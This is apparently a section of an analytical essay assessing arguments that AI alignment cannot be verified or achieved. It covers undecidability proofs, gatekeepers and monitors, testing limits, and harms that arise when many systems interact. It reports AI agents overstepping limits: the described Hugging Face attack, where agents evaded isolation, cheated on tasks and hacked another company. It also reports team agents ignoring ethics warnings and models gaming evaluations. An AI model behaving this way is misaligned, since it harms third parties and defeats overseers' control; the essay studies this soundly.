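Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence, but their definition of containment is very strict. It requires a control strategy that stops the system whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. Keeping the machine switched off prevents all harm but doesn't meet this definition, because it also blocks harmless actions. The same is true of allowing only a short list of simple actions. The theorem rules out a strategy that makes no mistakes, but not one whose only mistakes are blocking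 harmless actions.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use a more general theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property that depends on what a program does rather than on how its text is written, provided that some programs have the property and others don't. Rice proved that no checker can decide such a property correctly for all programs. The proof is similar, and uses a program that runs *T* on *I* and then behaves like a program that has the property. Alfonseca and colleagues note that being superintelligent is one such property, so people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence exists.

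But Rice's theorem applies equally to unimportant properties of programs. No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter Q, yet programmers can easily write programs that print it and programs that don't. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that people already run billions of programs without a formal guarantee that they are safe.

The usual reply to these theorems is that a result about all programs leaves open what can be proved about a particular one. Any single program either will do harm at some point or never will, and the only difficulty is finding out which. This is easy if the program doesn't contain the harmful instruction and can't acquire it, but in other cases it is extremely hard. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it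 finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. When the paper was written, mathematicians had neither proved nor disproved the conjecture, and they knew of no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A proof of the conjecture would also prove that this program is safe, and Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof.

Developers could also choose to build programs that they can check. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think that a superintelligence could not help with epidemics or climate change under such restrictions, because it would have to be written in a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. The language is a weak reason, since people write easily checked programs in general-purpose languages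 every day. The huge range of inputs is a better reason, but it makes checking require much more computation without making it undecidable.

### Systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI system, and conclude that developers should build guarantees into the design instead of trying to verify the finished system. Turing's problem arises because some programs run forever, so the researchers propose systems that always stop. Most neural networks already do, because a network with a fixed number of layers carries out a fixed number of calculations and then gives its answer. If its input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle run it on all 2^*L* inputs and check every answer, so checking such a network is a decidable problem.

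Nobody could do this for a language model, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ forms. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each answer as it appears. A second program, the judge, examines every output and replaces any that it rejects with a standard answer that it accepts. The system's final output then always passes the judge's check. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the judge changes the system's behaviour instead of predicting what the network will do.

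The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say defining the judge is the main difficulty. At Meta, a judge could easily have checked whether the engineer had approved the forum post, but not whether a colleague would follow the advice and expose company data. Großmann also cites a proof that language models can be built for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is intractable in some settings.

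An AI agent runs a network repeatedly, and this loop may never end even though each run does. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. This small capability restriction provably makes questions about the agent's behaviour decidable. But they stress that decidability doesn't guarantee alignment, and that the checking could still take far too long.

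### Finite but intractable

Real computers have limited memory, so the undecidability results do not strictly apply to them. A closed machine with *m* bits of memory has at most 2^*m* states. If it runs for more than 2^*m* steps, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so anyone who has watched it for that long has seen everything it will ever do. But even for *m* = 300, 2^*m* is larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so the relevant obstacle for real systems is intractability.

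In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that checking whether a system is perfectly safe is *coNP-complete*. For problems of this type, one counterexample proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm a yes in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Yao starts from a logical formula with *m* true-or-false variables. The system takes values for these variables as input, and behaves safely if they make the formula true and unsafely if they make it false. It is therefore perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^*m* inputs, and checking this is a well-known coNP-complete problem.

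The formula might be false for only one input in 2^*m*, where *m* is the number of variables, so the proof in the paper's appendix covers only checkers with error tolerances below 2^−*m*. Yao claims that it also covers practical standards, such as one failure in a billion, for any sufficiently complex system, but the proof implies the opposite. Because 2⁻³⁰ is slightly less than one in a billion, the theorem doesn't cover that standard for systems with 30 or more variables, and the gap between the standard and the required tolerance grows as the system becomes more complex.

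Random testing can enforce that standard, and the number of tests needed does not grow with *m*. If a system fails at least once in a billion uses on average, three billion random tests have about a 95% chance of catching a failure. But testers have to sample from the situations the system will actually face, and they can't sample situations that don't exist yet.

Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable misaligned system would search for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. This is a good objection to random testing, but it is about the worst input for a given system, whereas the theorem is about the worst system for a given checker. The loopholes that a system looks for are not necessarily hard for others to find. The two worst cases coincide only if someone, possibly the AI itself, designs a system to defeat the checker.

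Yao also argues that training will almost never find a safe system because the safe settings of a network's parameters take up zero volume among all possible settings. The proof wrongly assumes that an arbitrarily small change to the parameters can always push a network's safety margin below the required minimum. As Yao says, the margin varies continuously, so if a network has twice the required margin, every nearby network also has more than the minimum, and those networks take up a positive volume. Yao's experiment is also hard to reconcile with the claim. Only 0.372% of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies met a looser standard, a hazard rate below 1%, but developers do not choose their systems at random.

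*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a more useful version of the intractability result. Ideally, a method of checking alignment would be *sound* (it never certifies a misaligned system), *complete* (it never rejects an aligned one) and *tractable* (the time it takes does not become unmanageable as systems get larger). Agarwal argues that no method can have all three properties for every network and an unlimited range of inputs, but that any two are possible.

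Part of the case rests on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about a common type of network in which each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. Once a checker knows which units output zero, the rest is simple algebra. But *n* units can have up to 2^*n* such patterns, and no known method always avoids checking a vast number of them. Agarwal also uses Rice's theorem, but concedes that it does not strictly apply to today's language models, which have limited memory and numerical precision. Großmann cites an even stricter limit on checking one simplified type of language model, but notes that such results do not make every restricted system hard to check.

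In practice, checkers differ in which of the three properties they give up. Exact solvers are sound and complete but may take exponential time, so engineers use them on small networks such as those in embedded controllers. Faster methods can remain sound by checking only a limited range of inputs. The usual safety tests for language models are tractable but not sound, because a bad model can pass them.

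Agarwal illustrates this with a network of 32 hidden units that is meant to output at least 0.5 for every point in a square. A fast, sound method that calculates the highest and lowest values each layer could produce certified this property for a region covering 49% of the square, but was inconclusive for regions covering 64% or more. Agarwal takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but the example is too easy to confirm it. Thirty-two lines, one per hidden unit, divide the square into at most 529 pieces, and an exact solver could check them all. The network was also right at only 95% of the test points, so the property may not hold across the whole square, in which case a sound method should not certify it.

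Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that Melo and colleagues gain little by considering only finite systems. The objection uses a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program *T*, one can write a logical sentence describing a table that records each step of *T*'s run and ends when *T* stops. Some finite table fits the description if and only if *T* stops. No procedure can tell for every program whether it stops, so no procedure can tell for every such sentence whether a finite table fits it. No procedure can therefore certify every safety rule that holds in finite systems of every size.

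However, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can in principle check any one fixed finite system. A developer releasing a particular model on known hardware needs to check only that system. The objection therefore matters only if the system may change, and Gumbau Mezquita expects an AGI to change by rewriting its own code. A second theorem, which applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, covers this case. If a method of self-modification turns some safe systems into unsafe ones, then under certain technical conditions no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a system will still be safe after its next change. Adding a second AI as a supervisor does not help if the supervisor can also rewrite itself.

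The theorem assumes that the system can change itself in ways that may make it unsafe. Developers can limit changes to types they have proved harmless, or stop the system after each change and check it again. Gumbau Mezquita discusses similar measures, which make the system somewhat less general or slower, and concludes that only "narrow" AI can have a permanent certificate of safety. But "narrow" here includes any system whose behaviour has stopped changing, however broad its abilities. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that whether any particular system becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

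These results give premise 2 qualified support. They give reason not to expect a fast, error-free test that works on every AI system. But they don't rule out verifying a system that developers have designed to be easy to check, which is one reason Yao lists limiting capability as a possible response. Yao's other two possible responses are to accept risks that nobody can verify and to invent new approaches to safety.

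### What a cautious gatekeeper can certify

Pérez-Acle asks how much a gatekeeper can still achieve by reading an AI's programs and deciding which ones may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must base its decisions on evidence that a machine can check. Pérez-Acle considers three rules: a program must never open the safe, must never publish output that depends on a secret, and must eventually answer every request.

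A gatekeeper who watches a program will eventually expose it if it opens the safe. But no gatekeeper can clear every program that never does, because a program that has behaved well so far may open the safe at the next step. For the other two rules, the gatekeeper can neither clear every good program nor expose every bad one. For example, watching can't show that a program will never answer a customer, because a customer who has waited a year might get an answer tomorrow.

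Any gatekeeper that never clears an unsafe program also fails to clear some safe one, and Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program. It searches for evidence of its own safety that the gatekeeper would accept, and takes an unsafe action, opening a vault, only if it finds some. A reliable gatekeeper never accepts such evidence, because the program would then open the vault. The program therefore never opens it and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's code. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) similarly shows, by a different method, that no fixed checker can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity, and recommends that each case come with its own proof.

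A time limit makes every rule decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in a sealed environment until the time is up. But no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. As in Turing's proof, a program could consult the gatekeeper about itself and then do the opposite, so any verdict that left the program time to do this would be wrong.

However, a gatekeeper does not have to judge every program correctly. Let *O* be the set of programs that it must admit, and *P* the set of all programs that obey the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can admit every program in *O* and none outside *P* exactly when there is a set *A*, with *O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*, whose membership it can check. The gatekeeper then admits the programs in *A* and turns away the rest, which may include some safe programs.

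Existing software works like this. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core only if a built-in checker can prove them safe, so it rejects some safe programs. Other systems require each program to come with a safety proof that the system can check quickly. A third approach is to run the program and block any forbidden action it attempts. Whether a rule can be checked also depends on its wording. A finite record can show that a program called an auditing tool before it first changed a file, but not that the program will never take a particular action.

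A cautious gatekeeper can reject many safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined simplified models of programs and a very crude gatekeeper, which admitted only models that contained no forbidden action at all. It admitted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five.

Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs of up to 24 instructions to see how often the theoretical problem arises. About 1.6% of them were unsafe. Running the longest programs for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, but running programs for 128 steps missed none of any length. Random programs therefore rarely hide their violations for long. They are a poor model of what an AI would write, however, and Pérez-Acle does not claim that the rates apply to real agents. An AI trying to get past the gatekeeper would deliberately write programs that hide their violations for a long time. The theorem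 therefore matters most for systems that already lack intent alignment, and much less for a well-meaning system that might make mistakes.

### Finite tests and endless possibilities

The gatekeeper in these results can read the code it judges. Nobody can yet read a large neural network this way, so developers rely heavily on testing how it behaves. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues in the Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* that such tests can never show a model is aligned.

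A language model can encounter far more situations than anyone can test. Any set of test results fits infinitely many rules that differ in untested situations. Arvan compares a model that has learned to tell people the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power over humanity at the start of 2026, and to lie after that. No test before that date could have distinguished the two. The date has now passed, but the same argument can be made with any later date.

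An obvious reply to Arvan's argument is that the same is true of all empirical science. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that every emerald examined so far fits both the rule "emeralds are green" and the rule "emeralds are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise". No finite set of observations logically excludes the second rule. If this made alignment impossible, it would also make it impossible to know that a bridge will hold tomorrow. Arvan proposes influencing AI as societies influence people, through policing, deterrence and social incentives. But the evidence that these methods work is also finite, as is the evidence that capability restrictions work. The logical argument alone therefore gives no reason to prefer restriction to alignment.

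An endless supply of rival rules also doesn't prevent a tester from becoming confident. Suppose a tester initially gives a 50% chance that a model always behaves well, and a 2^−(*k*+1) chance that it first misbehaves on test *k*, for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These chances add up to 100%. After *n* good results, the chance that the model always behaves well is 1/(1 + 2^−*n*). This is over 99.9% after ten tests, even though infinitely many rivals remain possible.

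Arvan's example is harder to deal with, because the second model misbehaves only in a situation that testers cannot safely create. If the tester initially considers it a tenth as likely as the honest model, it will still be a tenth as likely after a million tests. The argument therefore depends on how likely such a model was before testing, and AI differs from emeralds in this respect. An emerald does not change colour because someone examines it, but Arvan notes that language models can recognise tests and give the answers they predict the testers want. Großmann cites a supporting experiment, in which models trained on descriptions of how safety evaluations work refused harmful requests more often on safety tests. This is a serious reason to distrust good test results, but it is evidence about particular models rather than a proof about all of them.

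Looking inside a model can help where testing its behaviour can't. Agarwal's second argument for the impossibility of certification shows why. Suppose a system takes a number between 0 and 1, answers "yes" if the number is above some threshold, and counts as aligned if that threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between those two numbers, so a tester who tries no input in that range cannot tell them apart. Any *n* tests leave an untested gap at least 1/(*n* + 1) wide.

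Agarwal presents this as a limit on every fast checker, but it applies only to a checker that sees nothing except inputs and answers. A checker that could read the threshold would find the answer immediately. Similarly, a model that behaves well only until a certain date must have some way of responding to the date, and researchers can look for it. Arvan objects that research on the inside of models also covers only a small share of the situations a model could face. This fairly describes current research on large models, but not every possible method. Someone who can read and understand a whole program does not need to observe it in each situation.

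Nobody can yet read large models that thoroughly, so testers have to choose which situations to check. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that when the range of tasks is large and samples are limited, rare situations with very bad results get too little coverage. Some *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in ways its designers did not want, is then unavoidable. Nayebi recommends concentrating oversight on the situations that matter most for safety instead of spreading it evenly.

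## Harm that arises when many systems and people interact

Even if developers could prove that each of their AI systems behaves well, they would still need to know what happens when thousands of them work alongside each other and people. Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose". A property composes if a whole has it whenever all of its parts do. Being made of steel composes, for example, but weighing less than a kilogram does not. A single example can show that good behaviour doesn't always compose, but not how often well-behaved systems do harm together or whether anyone could have predicted the harm.

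The harm can be mundane. Großmann points out that many institutions rely on the time and money it takes to submit a comment, an application or a legal filing to limit how many they receive. If AI reduces both, an office can receive far more than it can read, even if every submission is honest and every AI system does what its user wants.

### A feedback loop in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models such software as an urn of coloured balls. In the simplest case, a city has one police officer and two districts, A and B. Each red ball stands for a recorded crime in A, and each black ball for one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. The officer is equally likely to find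 a crime in either district, and adds another ball of the same colour after finding one.

Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, so A gets half of the patrols on average. If the officer records the next crime in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, and A's share rises to 2/3. The chance that the next two recorded crimes are both in A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. So A is equally likely to have none, one or two of the first two new records. More generally, after *n* new records, every number from 0 to *n* is equally likely for A.

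In the long run, A's share of the patrols settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. There is a 20% chance that one of these two identical districts ends up with over 90% of the patrols. More initial data would reduce the role of luck. With 100 records for each district, A's final share would be between about 43% and 57% in 95% of cases. But if A started with 60 records and B with 40, A's expected share would stay at 60%, although crime is equally common in both districts.

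In this model the officer records crimes truthfully, and the software divides patrols in proportion to the records, as its designers intended. A tester who gave it a fixed set of accurate data would find nothing wrong. The problem appears only when the software's decisions determine what data it gets next.

Feedback can also make the result more predictable. If a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give B about 52% of them. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share approaches 100% instead. With rates this similar, and if early luck favoured neither district, B would reach 90% only after about 35 billion recorded crimes. But real software gives less weight to old records, which speeds this up. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with estimates of drug use in two districts of Oakland, California, one of which should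 have received 56.7% of the patrols. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

The researchers also found a simple remedy, which is to have the software discard each crime the officer finds with a probability equal to that district's current share of patrols. If A gets a share *x* of the patrols and crime rates are *λ*_A and *λ*_B, the chance of adding a record for A is *x* × *λ*_A × (1 − *x*), and for B it is (1 − *x*) × *λ*_B × *x*. The ratio of these is *λ*_A to *λ*_B, whatever *x* is, so the records come to reflect the true crime rates. The remedy also worked in simulations with a version of PredPol, a program that police forces have used.

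This example supports Großmann's claim about composition, but only weakly supports the claim that such harm is unforeseeable. Nobody could have predicted which of the two identical districts would get most of the patrols, but the researchers could predict that something would go wrong, explain why, and prevent it. However, their remedy assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail if they don't, and real crime records are often skewed.

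### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 a feedback loop between trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in US share prices. Investors were already worried about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 pm the Dow Jones index had fallen 2.5%, according to the US securities industry trade association SIFMA (2020). The value of waiting orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 share index, had also dropped from $6.0 billion to $2.7 billion.

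At 2:32 a mutual fund company, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to protect itself against a fall in the value of shares it owned. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that this was the largest one-day change in any trader's position in the contract that year. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the company used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. A sale of this size would usually take about five hours, according to Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, but the program finished in 20 minutes.

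In a joint report on the crash published that September, the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, found that high-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These traders use programs that buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold anything for long. The programs soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This reselling raised the trading volume, which made the mutual fund's program sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived.

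The strength of this loop depends on how often contracts are resold. Suppose other traders generate a volume *V* per minute, and each contract the fund sells adds *k* contracts to the volume, counting the sale itself and every resale. If the fund sells *s* contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × (*V* + *ks*) in the next. With *k* = 5, its sales level off at about 16% of *V* instead of 9%. If *k* is above about 11, each minute's sales are larger than the previous minute's until the order is complete. The multiplier 0.09 × *k* works like the factor *a* in a chain of errors.

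At 2:45:28 an automatic rule at the exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price then began to recover. The disruption had already spread to individual shares, and many firms had switched off the programs that traded them. More than 20,000 trades in these shares went through at prices at least 60% above or below their prices moments earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled those trades. The Dow fell as much as 9.1% below its opening level but recovered most of the loss the same afternoon.

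Daly notes in *The Telltale Trade* that regulators traced the crash to an ordinary investor's sale, though many people had blamed a plot by high-frequency traders. The selling program did what its user had told it to do. But selling "whatever the price" is a careless instruction for a sale of that size in a nervous market, so the harm came partly from bad design as well as bad interaction. A British trader, Navinder Sarao, also later pleaded guilty to market manipulation that included placing large orders that day which he meant to cancel. Economists disagree about how much this mattered.

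Hardly anyone could have predicted a crash at 2:45 that afternoon, but the exchange had prepared for sudden falls in general. Its five-second pause worked without anyone having to predict when a fall would happen or what would cause it.

### Experiments with teams of AI agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules and had no ethical training. Today's language models have had such training, so one might expect a team of them to catch each other's mistakes. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by giving the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.1.

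In ten of the tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US agencies had acted against companies, so that each offered a tempting but harmful way to make money. In one, the agents advised a regional bank on how to grow its profits, which a real lender had done by discriminating against some borrowers. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. A news recommender could get more views by promoting false stories, and a hospital system could cut costs by leaving more cases of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) untreated.

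AI graders scored the proposals for business value and for ethics, basing the ethics score on Anthropic's document about how its Claude models should behave. Teams scored higher than single agents on business value and lower on ethics. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from teams, confirmed the difference on a sample of 74. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the teams' proposals an average ethics score of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned full marks for ethics, but this explained only about 22% of the gap that the AI graders found.

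Transcripts suggest two reasons for the gap. A manager agent split each task into parts, and agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider the ethics of the whole. Agents that raised concerns had little effect, because others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed code that promoted as much misinformation as possible, and a second agent approved it despite having written a more balanced version itself. The gap did not depend much on the team's size, structure or roles, which Shen and colleagues varied across 90 versions of the consultancy.

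The ethics gap between single agents and teams depended heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the hospital task. In the news task, single agents and teams both behaved better than with the earlier model, but the gap stayed at 0.14. OpenAI's GPT models showed no consistent gap, and GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in a team.

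These results are good evidence that testing a single agent is not enough. They are weaker evidence that well-behaved agents form badly behaved teams, because cutting off a colleague who raises an ethical concern is already bad behaviour. The improvement with Opus 4.5 suggests that part of the problem lay in the agents. However, the gap in the news task did not narrow, which suggests that better agents do not always make better teams.

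Großmann cites two other experiments from 2026. De Marzo and colleagues studied how opinions spread among AI agents, and counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default position. They found that pressure to conform can push a whole population towards the opposite position. By this definition, an agent that gives in is no longer aligned, so the experiment shows that a group can change its members' behaviour, not that aligned members can form a misaligned group. Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared goal and let them communicate privately. Without being told to collude, some began to pursue conflicting goals, which made the group perform worse. Agents that discussed colluding did not always do it.

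Großmann acknowledges that these studies define alignment differently and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. He still concludes that developers have to establish alignment anew at each level, from the single model to the team to the society around it. This is plausible, but the requirement is familiar in engineering. Aircraft makers test every part and then the whole aircraft, because sound parts can interfere with each other. A society is much harder to test because nobody can try it out in advance, but a team of agents is more like an aircraft in this respect.

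More hopefully, a system can work well even when its parts are unreliable. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) points out that human institutions separate duties, audit accounts and have people check each other's work, so they don't depend on everyone having a good character. It describes a system of AI agents built on this principle, in which the agents that check a document each have access to different information. The software enforces these limits on access, so they don't depend on the agents following instructions. One checking agent judged that 52% of the documents it reviewed contained fabricated material, and the system sent them back for revision. In Shen's software teams, by contrast, reviewers mostly ran existing tests and approved the work.

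### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

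OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents with these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found a way to leave each other messages. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They believed a grader would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not running this check.

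The agents organised large joint projects, with some assigning work to others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. METR thinks similar agents working alone probably could not have done some of what the group did. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

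Some of this fits the argument from unpredictable consequences. OpenAI started an internal test that led, through a chain of events its staff had not foreseen, to an attack on another company. The chain included a flawed set of tasks, a gap in the isolation, a false belief about the grader and the agents' influence on each other. In a LessWrong discussion of METR's findings, titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one person wrote that people had long predicted ruthless and deceptive behaviour in pursuit of arbitrary goals. That person had not predicted details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice their own results.

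But METR found that the agents knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, so it was not an innocent action with unexpected effects. One agent noted that it was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". Breaking into another company's computers is wrong by the standard of intent alignment, whatever the consequences. An agent could recognise this without foreseeing the later events, and at least one concluded that the activity was malicious and did not take part.

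The incident is therefore mainly a failure of intent alignment, which interaction among the agents made much worse. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for some time before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, partly because they were inclined to help their "peers". The incident supports premise 2, that nobody can foresee or check what a system will do, better than premise 1, but even that support is limited, because OpenAI could have removed the impossible tasks, isolated the agents properly and monitored them more closely. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that impossible tasks are already known to encourage cheating.

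METR's account has important limits. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, and the two organisations agreed on a fixed list of questions. OpenAI could also redact unpublished information, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. The investigators could not query the main model involved. They also had so much material that they had to rely on AI agents to analyse it, mostly using a model that had taken part in the incident. They were not asked to determine how the behaviour had arisen in training.

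### Substrate-needs convergence

The most ambitious argument about interaction is *substrate-needs convergence*, which the systems theorist Forrest Landry developed and Remmelt Ellen has explained and defended online. The substrate is the physical material a system is made of. Landry and Ellen argue that even an AI that starts out with good values will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable through side effects it does not track. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, limits it to AI systems that form fully self-sufficient machine ecosystems, which do not exist today and would have to mine, manufacture and repair everything they need.

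*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* sets out the argument in nine steps. It begins with a version of premise 1. Every system, however intelligent, has limited sensors and an imperfect world model, so machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will have effects it didn't foresee. Some of these effects will make parts of the system last longer, grow or spread. Those parts become more common, as in evolution, even if nobody intended it. The next claim is that no system could have enough control to stop this process, so parts that serve their own growth gradually replace parts that serve the original goals. Finally, machines and living things need different physical conditions, and machines have the competitive advantage, so in the long run the machines destroy all biological life.

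For example, suppose some of the machine factories happen to release a chemical that dries the surrounding air. Their equipment corrodes more slowly, so these factories last longer and build more new factories with the same design. After many generations, most factories release the chemical, and the surrounding land becomes too dry for plants. No part of the system had this as a goal, and the system's goals may never have changed.

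The first steps of the argument are reasonable, because unforeseen effects are inevitable in a system of that size and anything that copies itself with variations is subject to selection. Most of the dispute is about whether the system could keep correcting the errors. Selection alone doesn't determine whether variants take over. Suppose that in each generation 0.1% of the system's parts turn into variants that spread 10% faster than the others, and that the system finds and removes 20% of all variants. Each generation then multiplies the variants' share by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 before new ones appear, so the share never exceeds about 0.8%. If the system removes only 5% of them, the multiplier is about 1.045 and the variants take over.

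Defenders of the theory have to show that correction always fails. Their best argument is that selection also favours variants that are hard to detect, so the rate at which they are removed may fall over time. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares this to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but some resist it and kill the body. Yet many animals live long lives before this happens, and the theory gives no estimate of how long an AI could keep such variants under control. When a reader asked for a proof that sufficient control is impossible, a defender replied that people would first have to understand the argument's overall shape. The article claims only that the theory is plausible, although some proponents of the theory say they can prove it.

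In the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, one reader also objected that small errors don't have to add up, since engineers already run complicated systems with very low failure rates and use backups to cancel mistakes. Defenders answered that backups work well in aircraft partly because the software isn't constantly changing, whereas a self-sufficient AI would keep learning and rebuilding itself. They also cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight despite layers of inspection. That case shows that control sometimes fails, but the theory is true only if control eventually fails in every possible system, and badly enough to end all life.

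Another reader proposed a hundred layers of defence, each of which would report any other layer that stopped working. If the layers failed independently, a simultaneous failure would be almost impossible, but they might share a weakness that makes them all fail together. The article's author replied that a more intelligent AI is also more complex, and that the difficulty of controlling it grows faster than its ability to control itself. This would answer the objection if true, but the author admitted that it rests on mathematics he could not understand or explain.

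The same reader pointed out that evolution favours reproduction, yet birth rates have fallen in much of the world because people have other goals. This shows that goals can override selection for several generations, but not that they can do so forever, since people who have more children may pass on whatever led them to do so.

Some readers thought the argument would also count against humanity, because people change the world in ways they can't foresee. Defenders reply that people depend on the natural world and suffer when they damage it, which gives them a reason to stop, whereas self-sufficient machines would not depend on it. But an AI that cared about people would also have a reason to stop, even if it did not need them. Defenders would have to argue that this reason would gradually disappear, which again assumes that the AI can't keep control of its parts.

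The claim that machines and living things can't share a planet also deserves more scrutiny. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* treats it as uncontroversial because making computer chips requires temperatures and chemicals that would kill people. But chip factories keep those conditions inside sealed equipment, and people work next to it. Different needs lead to conflict only if the machines expand until there is no room left, so the claim depends on the argument's earlier steps about growth.

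Perhaps the most useful objection is that an intelligent and well-meaning AI would notice the danger itself. It could stop modifying its own machinery, shut itself down, or refuse to automate some of its maintenance so that it still depended on people. The article's reply is that if the only safe AI is one that holds itself back, somebody else will build one that doesn't. This may be true, but it is a different argument, which concedes that a safe AI of this kind is possible and predicts that competition will prevent people from relying on it. The problem would then be to get everyone to accept the same limit, and no theorem about control shows whether that can be done.

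## Whether alignment requires predicting consequences

An AI might stop modifying its own machinery because it can't tell where the changes would lead. It would then be acting well without foresight, which counts against premise 3, that alignment requires foresight. If that premise is false, short prediction horizons and the lack of a general safety test are good reasons for caution, but they don't make alignment impossible.

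### Judging an action before and after the fact

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. In his view, an assistant who buys apples for someone, not realizing that they prefer oranges, is mistaken but still aligned. An assistant who knows too little about the world to see that an action has a bad side effect is also aligned. Better knowledge would make this assistant more useful, but not more aligned.

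Premise 3 is false if alignment is defined this way. A proponent can reply that people harmed by an AI's mistakes won't care about its motives, and that they need outcome alignment. Christiano also calls his own definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody is sure what it means for a machine to try to do something. A system's goals may differ from what its training rewarded, just as most people don't try to have as many descendants as possible even though evolution favoured humans who had many.

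Judging alignment by outcomes has worse problems. Großmann's imaginary AI that invents the Transformer in 2000 might look aligned in 2010, misaligned in 2040 and aligned again in 2100, and nobody has said what date should decide the matter. Großmann also points out that AI systems can shift the values by which people later assess them, so a system could pass the test partly by changing those values.

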